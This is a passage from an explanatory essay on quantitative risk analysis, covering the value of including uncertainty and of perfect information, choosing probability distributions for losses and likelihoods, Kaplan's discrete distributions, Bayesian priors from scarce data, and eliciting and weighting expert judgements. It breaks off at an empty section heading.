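Henrion's best-known example is a traveller deciding when to leave home for a flight. The median drive to the airport car park takes 60 minutes, and the median walk from there to the gate takes 10. Both times have lognormal distributions, and about two-thirds of drives take between 46 and 78 minutes. The traveller must be at the gate 20 to 40 minutes before departure, most likely 30. Each minute allowed for the trip is a minute lost at home, and missing the plane is as bad as losing about 400 more.

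A traveller who treats the best guesses as certain adds 60, 10 and 30 minutes and leaves 100 minutes before the flight. This traveller will miss the plane slightly more than half the time, and the expected loss is 313.7 minutes. Leaving 140 minutes ahead gives the lowest expected loss, 151 minutes, and a less than 3% chance of missing the plane. The expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) is the difference between the two expected losses, 162.7 minutes per trip.

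Missing the plane means a mean loss of about 412 minutes, so leaving 100 minutes ahead has an expected loss of about 100 + 52% × 412 = 314 minutes, and leaving 140 minutes ahead has one of about 140 + 2.7% × 412 = 151. The gain is large because being a minute too late loses hundreds of times as much time as being a minute too early. Henrion's *Catching a plane example and EVIU* gives a later version with shorter times, in which the best guess is 80 minutes and the best decision is to allow about 110. Allowing only the best guess again gives about a 50% chance of missing the plane.

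The EVIU depends on what counts as a best guess. *Expected value of information*, part of the manual for the modelling program Analytica, sets each uncertain quantity to its middle value, usually the median. Others use the mean. The choice makes little difference for the traveller, since the means add up to 102 minutes and allowing that long would still mean missing the plane about 45% of the time.

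When a loss is skewed, the choice between using its mean and its median can change the decision. The standby for the hospital's patient-records system would save about $143,000 a year at the mean loss of $2.85m, but only $100,000 at the median of $2m. If the standby cost $120,000 a year, a hospital that used the median would reject it and be about $23,000 a year worse off on average. A hospital that used the mean would buy it, and knowing the rest of the distribution would not improve that decision.

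### The value of perfect information

An older measure, which Ronald Howard proposed in 1966, puts a price on removing uncertainty. The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, compares the best decision under uncertainty with the decisions someone would make if they always learned x first:

EVPI = E[L(d*, x)] − E[min L(d, x)],

where the minimum is over all decisions d, separately for each value of x. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes it as the expected benefit lost by having to decide before the true state of the world is known.

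A traveller who knew exactly how long each trip would take could leave at the last possible moment and never miss a plane. The average loss would then be about 102 minutes, so perfect information would save someone who already leaves 140 minutes ahead about 49 minutes on average, less than a third of what allowing for the uncertainty saved.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the most anyone should pay for research before a decision, since real research is rarely perfect. According to Analytica, learning that a quantity is close to its expected value often doesn't change the decision, and most of the information's value may come from discovering that the quantity is extreme. An overconfident assessor whose range leaves out those extremes will therefore usually undervalue research.

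Analysts also use both measures in stochastic programming, a mathematical method for planning under uncertainty. There they call the EVIU the "value of the stochastic solution" when the best guesses are means, and *Modelling uncertainty in coupled electricity and gas systems* (2020) calls it the "expected cost of ignoring uncertainty". Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience*, calculated both measures for flood protection at 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes in Texas. In their model, 122 of these flood in at least one of 27 storm scenarios. A public agency has to build the flood walls before it knows which storm will come. If the water rises above a facility's wall, the facility closes and evacuates its patients. The higher the water rises above the wall, the more repairs cost.

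The team compared a plan that considers every scenario with one that replaces each facility's flood depths by their average. These are the expected losses from their figures, not counting the cost of the walls:

| Budget for walls | Loss if planners use average depths | Loss if planners use all scenarios | Gain from including uncertainty | Further gain from perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
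| $50m | $766m | $556m | $210m | $121m |
| $300m | $766m | $202m | $564m | $22m |
| $600m | $766m | $10m | $755m | $10m |

Planners who use average depths do no better with $600m than with $50m, probably because they expect no damage once the walls reach the average depth and see no reason to build more. For example, a hospital that stays dry in nine of ten equally likely storms and is under ten feet of water in the other has an average depth of one foot. A one-foot wall would not keep the hospital open in that storm and would cut the repair bill by only a tenth. Planners who consider every storm keep building. As their budget grows, they can protect against nearly all of the storms, so knowing which one will come is worth less to them.

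These losses are modelled, and planning for average depths is a weak baseline. Flood engineers commonly design for a severe flood, and experienced travellers don't accept an even chance of missing the plane. The EVIU is the gain over somebody who ignores uncertainty completely, so the gain over somebody with a sensible safety margin will be smaller. A traveller who always allows 140 minutes instead of 100 would gain nothing from Henrion's model.

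The calculation also assumes that the analyst's distributions are right. If they are, neither measure can be negative, and *Dynamic Carbon Intensity Indicator (CII) Management in Stochastic Tramp Shipping Market* (2025) reproduces the standard proof. The EVIU can't be negative because, by definition, no decision has a lower expected loss than d*. But an analyst who uses wrong distributions can make a worse decision than one who ignores uncertainty. If the trip to the airport never took more than 100 minutes, the traveller who left 140 minutes ahead would waste at least 40 minutes every time.

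### When averages are enough

Many decisions depend only on expected loss. If the number of events and the loss per event are independent, the expected loss is the product of their means, and no other feature of the distributions affects these decisions. If the hospital can afford the worst losses, it needs only the 10% chance and the mean loss of $2.85m to decide about the standby. A defender of simple estimates can fairly ask why the hospital should spend time on anything else.

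Being unsure of a probability doesn't change the expected loss from a single event either, as the example of the hospital's uncertain failure frequency showed. If the chance of a $1m fire at a site is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, the expected loss is $100,000, the same as if the owner were certain that the chance was 10%. Only the average probability matters, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

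Even when the loss is curved, using the mean can lead to the best decision. Suppose a planner chooses a number d and faces a penalty of (d − x)², where x is 1 or 9 with equal chance. The best choice is the mean, 5. A planner who ignores the uncertainty also chooses 5 and expects no penalty. The penalty will be 16, but no other choice has a lower average penalty. This is called certainty equivalence, because the best decision is the same as it would be if x were certain to equal its mean. Engineers rely on it to control systems with linear equations and quadratic costs, provided that random disturbances add to the system's state and they know the coefficients in its equations. Under certainty equivalence, the EVIU is zero, even though ignoring uncertainty gives the wrong forecast of the loss.

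Focusing too much on extreme outcomes can also lead to worse decisions. An appendix on uncertainty from the National Academies warns regulators that basing decisions on the tail of a distribution instead of its mean will typically waste scarce resources and can make people cynical about the benefits of regulation. A regulator with hundreds of separate hazards to reduce will usually prevent more harm by comparing their average harms than by focusing on the worst case for each.

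This is a strong argument for leaving out distributions when only expected loss matters, but it doesn't justify using ratings, because it requires means on a ratio scale. Assessors have to supply those means, and someone asked for a best guess may give the most likely value or the median instead. Converting the hospital's median loss of $2m to its mean of $2.85m requires some idea of the spread. Someone also has to check that the number of events and their size are independent.

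### One event and many

The argument from averages fails when the same uncertain probability applies to many events and the decision depends on how many of them happen. Suppose a company has ten sites that all run the same control software. If the software has a certain flaw, each site has a 20% chance of an accident this year. Otherwise no site can have one. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the software has the flaw, so the probability of an accident at each site is 10%. A second company also has ten sites and knows that each has a 10% chance of an accident, independently of the others.

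| | Chance known to be 10% | Chance 0 or 20%, the same at all sites |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of accidents | 1 | 1 |
| No accidents | 35% | 55% |
| Four or more accidents | 1.3% | 6.0% |

The 35% chance of no accidents is 0.9¹⁰. The 55% chance is the average of 100%, the chance without the flaw, and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, the chance with it. Shared uncertainty makes both a year with no accidents and a year with many accidents more likely. If each company can pay for three accidents but not four, the company with the suspect software is nearly five times as likely to go bankrupt.

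The difference arises because the flaw is present at all ten sites or at none. If each site had its own software, with an independent 50% chance of a flaw, the probability of no accidents would go back to 35%. The same arithmetic applies to one site over ten years if the chance of an accident is unknown but constant.

Using only the average also hides the value of finding out more. Suppose each accident costs $1m, and protection that would prevent it costs $120,000 per site. At a 10% chance of an accident, the protection isn't worth buying, because it saves only $100,000 per site on average. The company with the suspect software shouldn't buy it either if it has to decide today, so its EVIU is zero. But if it could first find out whether the software is flawed, and it was, the company would spend $1.2m protecting all ten sites to avoid an expected $2m of accidents. There is a 50% chance of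 that $800,000 gain, so the EVPI is $400,000. The company that knows the chance is 10% would gain nothing from a test, though both companies could enter the same 10% in a risk register.

### Are we alone in the galaxy?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, found the same effect in estimates of the number of civilisations in the Milky Way. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the huge number of places where intelligent life could arise and the absence of any sign of it. Discussions of it often use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets with life and the number of years a civilisation lasts. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor.

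Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the effect of leaving out uncertainty with a toy example in which the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine factors. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so their product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations on average. If one in a billion were exactly right, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when the team drew the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

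The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. But the best guesses give the wrong probability that there are no civilisations. Several factors can easily turn out low together, which makes the chance of life low at every star, just as a software flaw affects all ten sites.

For the real equation, the team chose a distribution for each factor to represent current scientific knowledge. The mean number of civilisations was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. There was a 52% chance that the number was below one, which the team treated as the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Someone deciding whether to fund a search for alien signals would get a very different impression from the mean than from the 52% probability.

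This result depends mainly on one judgement. Sandberg and colleagues are so unsure how readily life begins that they gave its rate a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published values for all the other factors, that distribution leaves a 41% chance that the number of civilisations is below one. A biologist who was confident that life starts easily would reject this distribution and get a much lower probability.

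To rely less on their own opinions, the team also took the values that other researchers had published for each factor and recombined them at random, which gave a 30% chance that the number was below one. Both calculations treat the factors as independent, but life could spread between planets, or a burst of radiation could sterilise many of them, which would link the fates of different places. The team modelled both possibilities and found only a modest effect.

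## How can an uncertain likelihood or loss be written as a distribution?

Suppose a company thinks a data breach would cost between $100,000 and $10m. An analyst can't calculate an expected loss or run a simulation until somebody decides how probable the values in that range are and whether the loss could fall outside it. The assessor can give only the range, add a most likely value, or describe a whole distribution, and the analyst has to assume whatever the assessor leaves out.

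### A range and nothing else

The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, which covers information security, defines the minimum and maximum of a range as the ends of a 90% interval, while other methods define them as absolute limits. An analyst who mistakes a 90% interval for absolute limits excludes outcomes with a combined probability of 10%, including all the worst ones.

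If the assessor knows only the limits, the usual choice is a uniform distribution, which makes every value between them equally likely. Mishra (2002) justifies this choice by the principle of maximum entropy in *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models*, a report written for the Swedish nuclear waste company SKB. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the principle is to choose the most even distribution that fits the known facts. Putting a peak in the middle of the range would mean assuming, without evidence, that the middle values are more likely.

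But "equally likely" depends on the scale. If $100,000 and $10m are absolute limits, a uniform distribution gives a mean loss of $5.05m and a 91% chance that the loss exceeds $1m. A log-uniform distribution, in which a loss between $100,000 and $1m is as likely as one between $1m and $10m, gives a mean of $2.15m and a 50% chance of exceeding $1m. Mishra suggests the log-uniform when a range covers several orders of magnitude. This is sensible, but it relies on experience of how such quantities behave, which someone who knew only the limits wouldn't have. That person could instead keep the limits and put no distribution between them.

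### Three-point estimates

With a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b, the simplest distribution is triangular. The probability density rises in a straight line from a to m and falls in a straight line to b. The PERT distribution has the same limits and the same peak but follows a smooth curve. It takes its name from the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, a project-planning method of the 1950s. Their means are

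triangular: (a + m + b) / 3

PERT: (a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose repairs to a flooded data centre would take at least 2 days, most likely 4 and at most 12. Triangular and PERT distributions can both be built from these three estimates, and both rule out repairs longer than 12 days. The mean is 6 days with the triangular distribution and 5 with PERT. The chance that repairs take more than 10 days is 5% with the triangular distribution and 0.4% with PERT. PERT therefore suits an assessor who trusts the most likely value, and the triangular distribution suits one who takes the extremes more seriously.

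The PERT formula has had critics for decades. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of Subjective Distributions in PERT* mentions complaints that the original formulas are inaccurate and that they apply only to beta distributions, the family PERT belongs to, when there is no prior reason to expect one. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* offers approximations that also use three points but, if the inputs are accurate, are several orders of magnitude more accurate for the means and variances of beta distributions. People can also judge the points these approximations use more reliably than an absolute maximum, because they have probably never seen anything close to the maximum.

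Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use PERT without asking experts for absolute limits. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The team then searches for the values of a and b that best reproduce the stated confidence. If an expert is 90% confident, the fitted distribution leaves about a 10% chance that the truth lies outside the range.

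### Events, probabilities and counts

A single number, the probability p, is enough to describe an event that either happens or doesn't. To simulate a 10% chance, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and counts the event as having happened if the number is below 0.1.

If p is itself uncertain, the usual choice is a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. Its density is proportional to

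pᵅ⁻¹ (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹,

and its mean is α / (α + β). The larger α + β is, the narrower the distribution. With α = 2 and β = 18, the mean is 10% and the 90% interval runs from about 2% to 23%. With α = 20 and β = 180, the mean is still 10%, but the interval shrinks to about 7% to 14%. The two numbers also make a beta distribution easy to update as new data arrive.

For the number of events in a period, both The Open Group and Mishra suggest a Poisson distribution. If events happen independently at an average rate λ, the probability of exactly n of them is

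P(n) = λⁿ exp(−λ) / n!.

Mishra's example is the number of waste containers that fail early, where λ is the number of containers times the chance that each one fails. At a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one event in a year is 9.5%, slightly below 10% because about one year in 200 has two or more events.

The Poisson distribution's variance always equals its mean, so it is too narrow when events cluster or the rate is uncertain. If accidents average two a year, it gives a 1.7% chance of six or more in one year. If the rate is equally likely to be one or three, the average is still two, but the chance of six or more rises to 4.2%. Analysts who expect this extra spread often use a negative binomial distribution, which results when the Poisson rate follows a gamma distribution.

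### A lognormal distribution from a 90% interval

A lognormal distribution, like the one for the hospital's losses, never goes below zero and allows for a few huge values. It also tends to arise when many independent quantities are multiplied together. The cost of a breach is roughly the number of records times the share that criminals misuse times the cost of each misuse. Because that is only three factors, the theory makes a lognormal distribution plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

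A loss is lognormal if its logarithm is normal. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. A normal quantity has a 90% chance of lying within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so

ln(low) = μ − 1.645σ

ln(high) = μ + 1.645σ,

where "low" and "high" are the ends of the 90% interval. Adding the two equations gives μ, and subtracting them gives σ:

μ = [ln(low) + ln(high)] / 2

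σ = [ln(high) − ln(low)] / 3.29.

For the breach, the logarithms of $100,000 and $10m are 11.51 and 16.12, so μ is 13.82 and σ is 1.40. The median is exp(μ), or $1m, and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), or about $2.7m. The logarithm of $50m minus μ, divided by σ, is 2.79, so the chance of a loss above $50m is the chance that a normal quantity is more than 2.79 standard deviations above its mean, or about 0.26%.

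A normal distribution with the same interval has a mean of $5.05m and a standard deviation of $3.0m. It gives a 4.7% chance of a negative loss, meaning the company would profit from the breach. Mishra warns about negative losses because people often use the normal distribution by default. It works well for measurement errors and for quantities such as people's heights, whose spread is small compared with their mean.

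Because the lognormal has only two parameters, the interval determines the whole distribution, and an assessor should check whether they believe the rest of it. Someone who thinks the breach is as likely to cost more than $3m as less can't use this lognormal, because its median is $1m. The result is also very sensitive to the probability assigned to the interval. If the assessor is overconfident and the interval has only an 80% chance of containing the loss, σ rises to 1.80, the mean to $5.0m and the chance of losing more than $50m to 1.5%, nearly six times as high.

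### What happens beyond the interval

Some losses have an even heavier tail than the lognormal. In a power-law tail, multiplying the loss by a given factor always divides the chance of exceeding it by the same amount. If the tail starts at $10m, where the chance of a larger loss is 5%, then

P(loss > x) = 5% × ($10m / x)ᵏ.

A smaller k gives a heavier tail. Each of the four distributions below gives a 5% chance of a loss under $100,000 and a 5% chance of one over $10m. The last matches the lognormal up to $10m and follows a power law with k = 1.5 above that.

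| Distribution | Mean | Chance of a loss above $50m | Loss with a one in 1,000 chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | $2.5m | 0 | $13m |
| Normal | $5.05m | Practically 0 | $14m |
| Lognormal | $2.7m | 0.26% | $76m |
| Lognormal with power-law tail | $3.1m | 0.45% | $136m |

A company that wants enough money to survive all but one breach in 1,000 would need $13m if losses are lognormal and $136m if they follow a power law, and the assessor's interval doesn't settle which distribution is right. The gap grows for larger losses. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is one in 2.5 million with the lognormal and one in 20,000 with the power law. If the power law's k is 1 or less, its mean is infinite, so there is no finite expected loss to compare with the price of a safeguard.

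Records of past losses seldom show which distribution to use either. Researchers have used lognormal, gamma and power-law distributions for cyber losses. An analyst can avoid choosing a shape by drawing directly from the recorded losses, but then the simulation will never produce a loss larger than the largest on record. Statistical tests of fit help mostly in the middle of the distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative probabilities in the data and those in the proposed distribution. With 100 losses, it rejects the distribution at the usual 5% level only if that gap exceeds about 14 percentage points. A distribution that fitted well elsewhere could therefore pass the test while giving zero probability to losses that occur 5% of the time.

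Mishra gives an example from Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada. A lognormal distribution fitted 1,000 simulated values of the spacing between water-carrying rock layers with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit, but it departed from the values at the extreme ends.

An assessor can also lose the tail by giving a range for the average loss instead of for a single loss. An insurer may be 90% sure that the average car claim costs between $4,000 and $5,000, although single claims run from $200 to $100,000. Using the first range for a single claim would imply that large claims are practically impossible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their three-point estimates and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. The estimates cover the experts' uncertainty about the mean, not the full spread of outcomes, so they probably underestimate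 the total risk when losses have heavy tails.

### Cutting off impossible values

Truncation removes values beyond a limit and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. Truncating the normal distribution for the breach at zero removes its negative losses, but it also raises the mean from $5.05m to $5.4m and reduces the chance of a loss below $100,000 from 5% to 0.35%, so the result no longer matches what the assessor said.

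Cutting off the upper end of a distribution can remove much of the risk. Truncating the lognormal at $50m removes only 0.26% of outcomes but lowers the mean by 8%, to $2.45m. If the limit is contractual, such as the most an insurer will pay, the analyst should instead count every larger loss as $50m, which gives a mean of $2.58m. With a very heavy tail, the mean depends largely on the limit. For a power law with k = 1, capping losses at $100m gives a mean of $3.2m, and capping them at $10 billion gives $5.5m.

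A limit on the loss needs a reason outside the model. For example, a hospital can't lose more patients than it has, and a company's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, though its customers and neighbours might lose more.

### Shapes chosen for convenience

A fair criticism of distributions is that analysts often choose the shape because it is easy to use. Mishra found that the reasons for a choice were "often hard to find" in safety studies of waste repositories. Many analysts relied on their own judgement, and others tried a handful of shapes and kept whichever fitted best, typically without considering what physical process had produced the data. Murray and colleagues say they used one family of distributions throughout for simplicity, although they list the lognormal and gamma as alternatives for costs. The Open Group recommends a lognormal for losses with a "fat tail"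 but takes no position on which distribution is right. It also doesn't require software makers to offer any particular distribution, so in practice the choice may depend on which ones a program includes.

This objection is stronger for some risks than for others. Mishra summarises a comparison by Hoffman, who found that the shape makes very little difference if the standard deviation is no more than about 30% of the mean, unless the analyst is interested in extreme values. For example, with a 90% interval of $0.9m to $1.1m, the normal and lognormal means differ by only about $3,000, but the chance of a loss above $1.2m is 0.05% with the normal and 0.11% with the lognormal. The breach's lognormal has a standard deviation about 2.5 times its mean, far above Hoffman's 30% limit.

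A point rating doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives no information about the tail. Repeating the calculation with a second distribution shape at least shows whether the decision depends on the choice of shape. For large models, where Mishra considers repeated runs impractical, analysts can reweight the existing results as if the inputs had come from another distribution, though this can't supply extreme values that the first run never produced. Mishra also reports a way to save effort, in which analysts give every input a crude uniform or log-uniform distribution, see which inputs matter most, and refine only those. The crude distributions have no tails, so this could miss an input that matters only at its extremes.

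A distribution also doesn't have to belong to a named family. Mishra recommends asking experts for percentiles because they can defend these more easily than the parameters of a formula. Donald Langmuir, one of the experts on Yucca Mountain, gave percentiles for a coefficient that describes how strongly sediments hold on to the radioactive element neptunium. Langmuir put the lowest possible value at 1, the 10th percentile at 10, the median at 40, the 95th percentile at 100 and the maximum at 1,000. No lognormal distribution fits these judgements, because one with the same median and 95th percentile would have a 10th percentile of about 20.

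### Kaplan's discrete distributions

Kaplan (1981), in *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, argued that analysts should replace each number with a distribution and each operation with a matching operation on distributions, because the numbers in real calculations are almost always significantly uncertain. The distributions may as well be lists of values with a probability for each, since practical calculations always involve splitting continuous quantities into pieces or cutting them off.

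SKB had used a list of this kind with just two values. For most inputs to an earlier safety study, it had only a reasonable value and a pessimistic one, so it gave the reasonable value a probability of 0.9 and the pessimistic value a probability of 0.1.

To multiply two independent quantities, Kaplan's method takes every pair of values, multiplies the values together and multiplies their probabilities together. Here the cost of a breach is the number of stolen records times the cost per record:

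| | $20 per record (60%) | $100 per record (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 records (50%) | $0.2m (30%) | $1m (20%) |
| 50,000 records (30%) | $1m (18%) | $5m (12%) |
| 200,000 records (20%) | $4m (12%) | $20m (8%) |

Two cells contain $1m, so the probability of a $1m loss is the sum of their probabilities, 38%. The mean loss is $3.12m, and the chance of losing $5m or more is 20%. Anyone can check the calculation by hand, and the assessor doesn't have to specify the shape of the distribution.

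A short list of values can still give a good estimate of a mean. Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, compared methods that replace a continuous distribution with three values. A well-known one gives the 5th and 95th percentiles a probability of 0.185 each and the median 0.63. For the lognormal breach, this produces a mean of $2.5m, against the exact $2.7m. But the largest loss in the approximation is $10m, so it would be useless for deciding how much money to hold against a disaster.

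The lists also grow quickly when quantities are multiplied. In *A method for inclusion of uncertainties in seismic PSA*, Raganelli and Ardron multiplied two quantities with five values each and got a result equivalent to a Monte Carlo simulation with 25 draws. Ten such quantities would produce 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. They concluded that the method was impractical for ordinary models of nuclear plants, which often involve many tens of combinations of failures.

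Kaplan's remedy was condensation, which merges the results into a shorter list before the next step. Kaplan and Lin (1987), in *An Improved Condensation Procedure in Discrete Probability Distribution Calculations*, improved it for calculations whose results are whole curves, replacing what they called a "spaghetti" of curves with a more regular set. Multiplying ten quantities one after another and condensing to five values each time takes only 225 multiplications of values. But each merger makes the result less precise, and the method requires each new quantity to be independent of the result so far. In a plant model, the same pump may appear in several combinations of failures, and condensing them separately would ignore that the pump either works in all of them or fails in all of them.

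## Where do the numbers come from when data are scarce?

Kaplan and Garrick, as noted earlier, treat a lack of data as a reason to use probability. Suppose the hospital's patient-records system has run for ten years without a long failure. A critic may say that any figure for next year's chance of one is invented, because there are no failures to count. But the hospital still has to judge that chance when it decides whether to buy a $100,000 standby that would halve it. The standby is worth buying if the chance is above about 7% a year, so a manager who turns it down is acting as if the chance were lower.

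One objection to using a number is that it can look better supported than it is. A rating of 3 looks like an opinion, but "8.3% a year" looks like a measurement, whether it rests on ten years of records or a thousand. Kaplan and Garrick write that someone always asks analysts how confident they are in a risk curve. They answer by putting a probability distribution on the frequency itself. An estimate of 8.3% based on ten years without a failure has a 90% interval from 0.5% to 24%. If the same estimate is based on 99 failures in 1,198 hospital-years, the interval is 7.1% to 9.7%. This meets the objection only if decision-makers see the interval along with the estimate.

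### Ten years without a failure

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. If φ is the unknown annual chance of a failure and E is the evidence, then

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E).

The prior, p(φ), is what the assessor believed before seeing the evidence. The likelihood, p(E | φ), is the probability of that evidence if φ were the true chance. Dividing their product by p(E) makes the probabilities add up to 100%, and the result is the posterior.

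A uniform prior treats every annual chance of failure, φ, from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If φ is constant and the years are independent, the probability of ten years without a failure is (1 − φ)¹⁰. The posterior density after ten such years is therefore 11(1 − φ)¹⁰, which has a mean of 1/12, or 8.3%. The probability that φ is below x is 1 − (1 − x)¹¹, which reaches 95% when x is about 24%.

The beta distribution makes this easy to do by hand. A uniform prior is a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 1. Each year with a failure adds 1 to α, and each year without one adds 1 to β, so the hospital ends up with α = 1 and β = 11. The table compares this with two other priors. The first, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is also meant to be neutral but puts more probability near 0 and 100%. The second has a mean of 5%, which the hospital might take from the experience of similar hospitals.

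| Prior | Mean before any data | Mean after 10 years without a failure | 95th percentile after 10 years | Mean after 100 years without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (α = 1, β = 1) | 50% | 8.3% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Jeffreys (α = ½, β = ½) | 50% | 4.5% | 17% | 0.5% |
| Similar hospitals (α = 1, β = 19) | 5% | 3.3% | 10% | 0.8% |

The critic is right that ten years of records don't settle whether the hospital should buy the standby. The answer depends on the prior. The uniform prior puts the chance of failure above the 7% threshold, and the other two put it below. But the uniform prior is hard to defend because it assumes, before any data, a 90% chance that the system fails more often than once a decade, which few people who run such systems would believe.

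### Data from similar cases

A better prior usually comes from a reference class, a group of similar cases with a known record. Kaplan and Garrick use the example of a power plant turbine that sometimes shuts down unexpectedly. The analyst forms the prior from general knowledge of the turbine's design and the records of similar turbines at other plants, then updates it with the plant's own record.

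The prior should count for more when the cases are more alike. Suppose 40 similar hospitals had 20 failures in 400 hospital-years, a rate of 5%. If every hospital had the same chance of failure, ten years without a failure at one of them would add little to the evidence, and its estimate would fall only to 4.9%. If hospitals differ a lot, their average is a weaker guide to any one of them, and the estimate might fall to 3.3%, as in the table. Kaplan and Garrick describe a two-stage method that first estimates how much the plants vary, then uses that spread as the prior for a single plant.

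A base rate also depends on which reference class is chosen. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, illustrate this with the belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. About 4% of countries had or probably had nuclear weapons. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well gives 13%, and counting only countries in the Middle East gives 17%. These figures differ by a factor of four, but all are far below the near-certainty that policymakers took from the intelligence reports. A base rate is only a starting point, and strong evidence about Iraq could have justified a much higher figure. Chang and colleagues criticize the analysts for leaving no record of having considered one.

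### Asking an expert for an interval

When there are few records of any kind, the numbers have to come from people. Expert elicitation, a structured way of getting them, begins with defining the quantity. "What would a data breach cost?" is too vague, because one expert may include lost customers and another only legal fees. A better question is "What would a theft of at least 10,000 customer records cost in total within two years, before any insurance payment?" Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest describing a thought experiment, a measurement that somebody could make in principle though not in practice. They say that in most applications, writing clear questions takes more time than anything else.

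The analyst then asks for the extremes before the middle, on the theory that people who start from a best guess stay too close to it. Experiments on question order have given mixed results. It also helps to ask how each extreme could happen. An expert who has to explain how a breach could cost $10m may remember a lawsuit or a regulator's fine that the first answer left out.

The next step is the equivalent bet, a test Hubbard teaches to managers. Suppose the expert's 90% interval for the cost of the breach is $100,000 to $10m. The analyst offers the expert a choice between two imaginary bets, each with a $1,000 prize. The first pays if the true cost falls inside the interval, and the second pays if the expert draws a coupon numbered 900 or lower from Kaplan and Garrick's basket of 1,000. An expert who prefers the basket is less than 90% confident in the interval and should widen it, while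 one who prefers to bet on the interval should narrow it. When the two bets look equally good, the interval matches what the expert believes. That belief can still be wrong, so the expert's answers also need to be checked against facts.

The analyst should also write down the reasons for each number, so that others can challenge them and the expert can revise the estimate when something changes. Cooke and colleagues find that one-on-one interviews bring out an expert's reasoning best. Group sessions are faster but engage each person less. They advise against mailing a questionnaire to a long list of experts and relying on enough of them to reply.

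### Combining several experts

The obvious way to combine intervals is to average their ends, and it can go badly wrong. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averages are 5 and 6, so the combined interval is narrow and lies entirely where neither expert expects the answer to be. Averaging the probabilities avoids this. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1, the combined probability that the quantity is below x is

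F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x).

With equal weights, each expert's interval gets at least 45% of the probability, and the result shows that the two disagree.

Even when only a single best estimate is needed, it is usually more accurate to average the experts' distributions and take the median of the result than to average their medians. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as averaging distributions.

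The cybersecurity paper *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) estimates how well a security control works from the judgments of eight specialists. Each specialist gives a median and a 90th percentile, and the model fits a beta distribution to each pair. It then averages the distributions twice, once with equal weights and once with more weight for specialists who rate their own expertise highly.

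In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts first answer separately and anonymously. They then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. This lets experts learn from each other without the most senior person dominating the discussion. However, some may move towards the group's view just to conform, which narrows the spread of answers without making them more accurate. An analyst can keep the first-round answers to see how far opinions moved and why.

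### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by how well they estimate, unlike equal weighting or weighting by self-rated expertise. Alongside the real questions, experts answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

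If pₖ are these expected shares and sₖ are the shares an expert actually gets on N questions, the mismatch is

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the analyst looks up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are two hypothetical experts who have each answered ten seed questions:

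| | Below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th percentile | T | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10.6 | 0.014 |

Expert A's intervals contain nine of the ten answers and expert B's contain five. A second score, for informativeness, is higher for experts whose distributions are more concentrated, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. If A and B were equally informative, A would get about 98% of the weight even without a cut-off.

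### Does performance weighting work?

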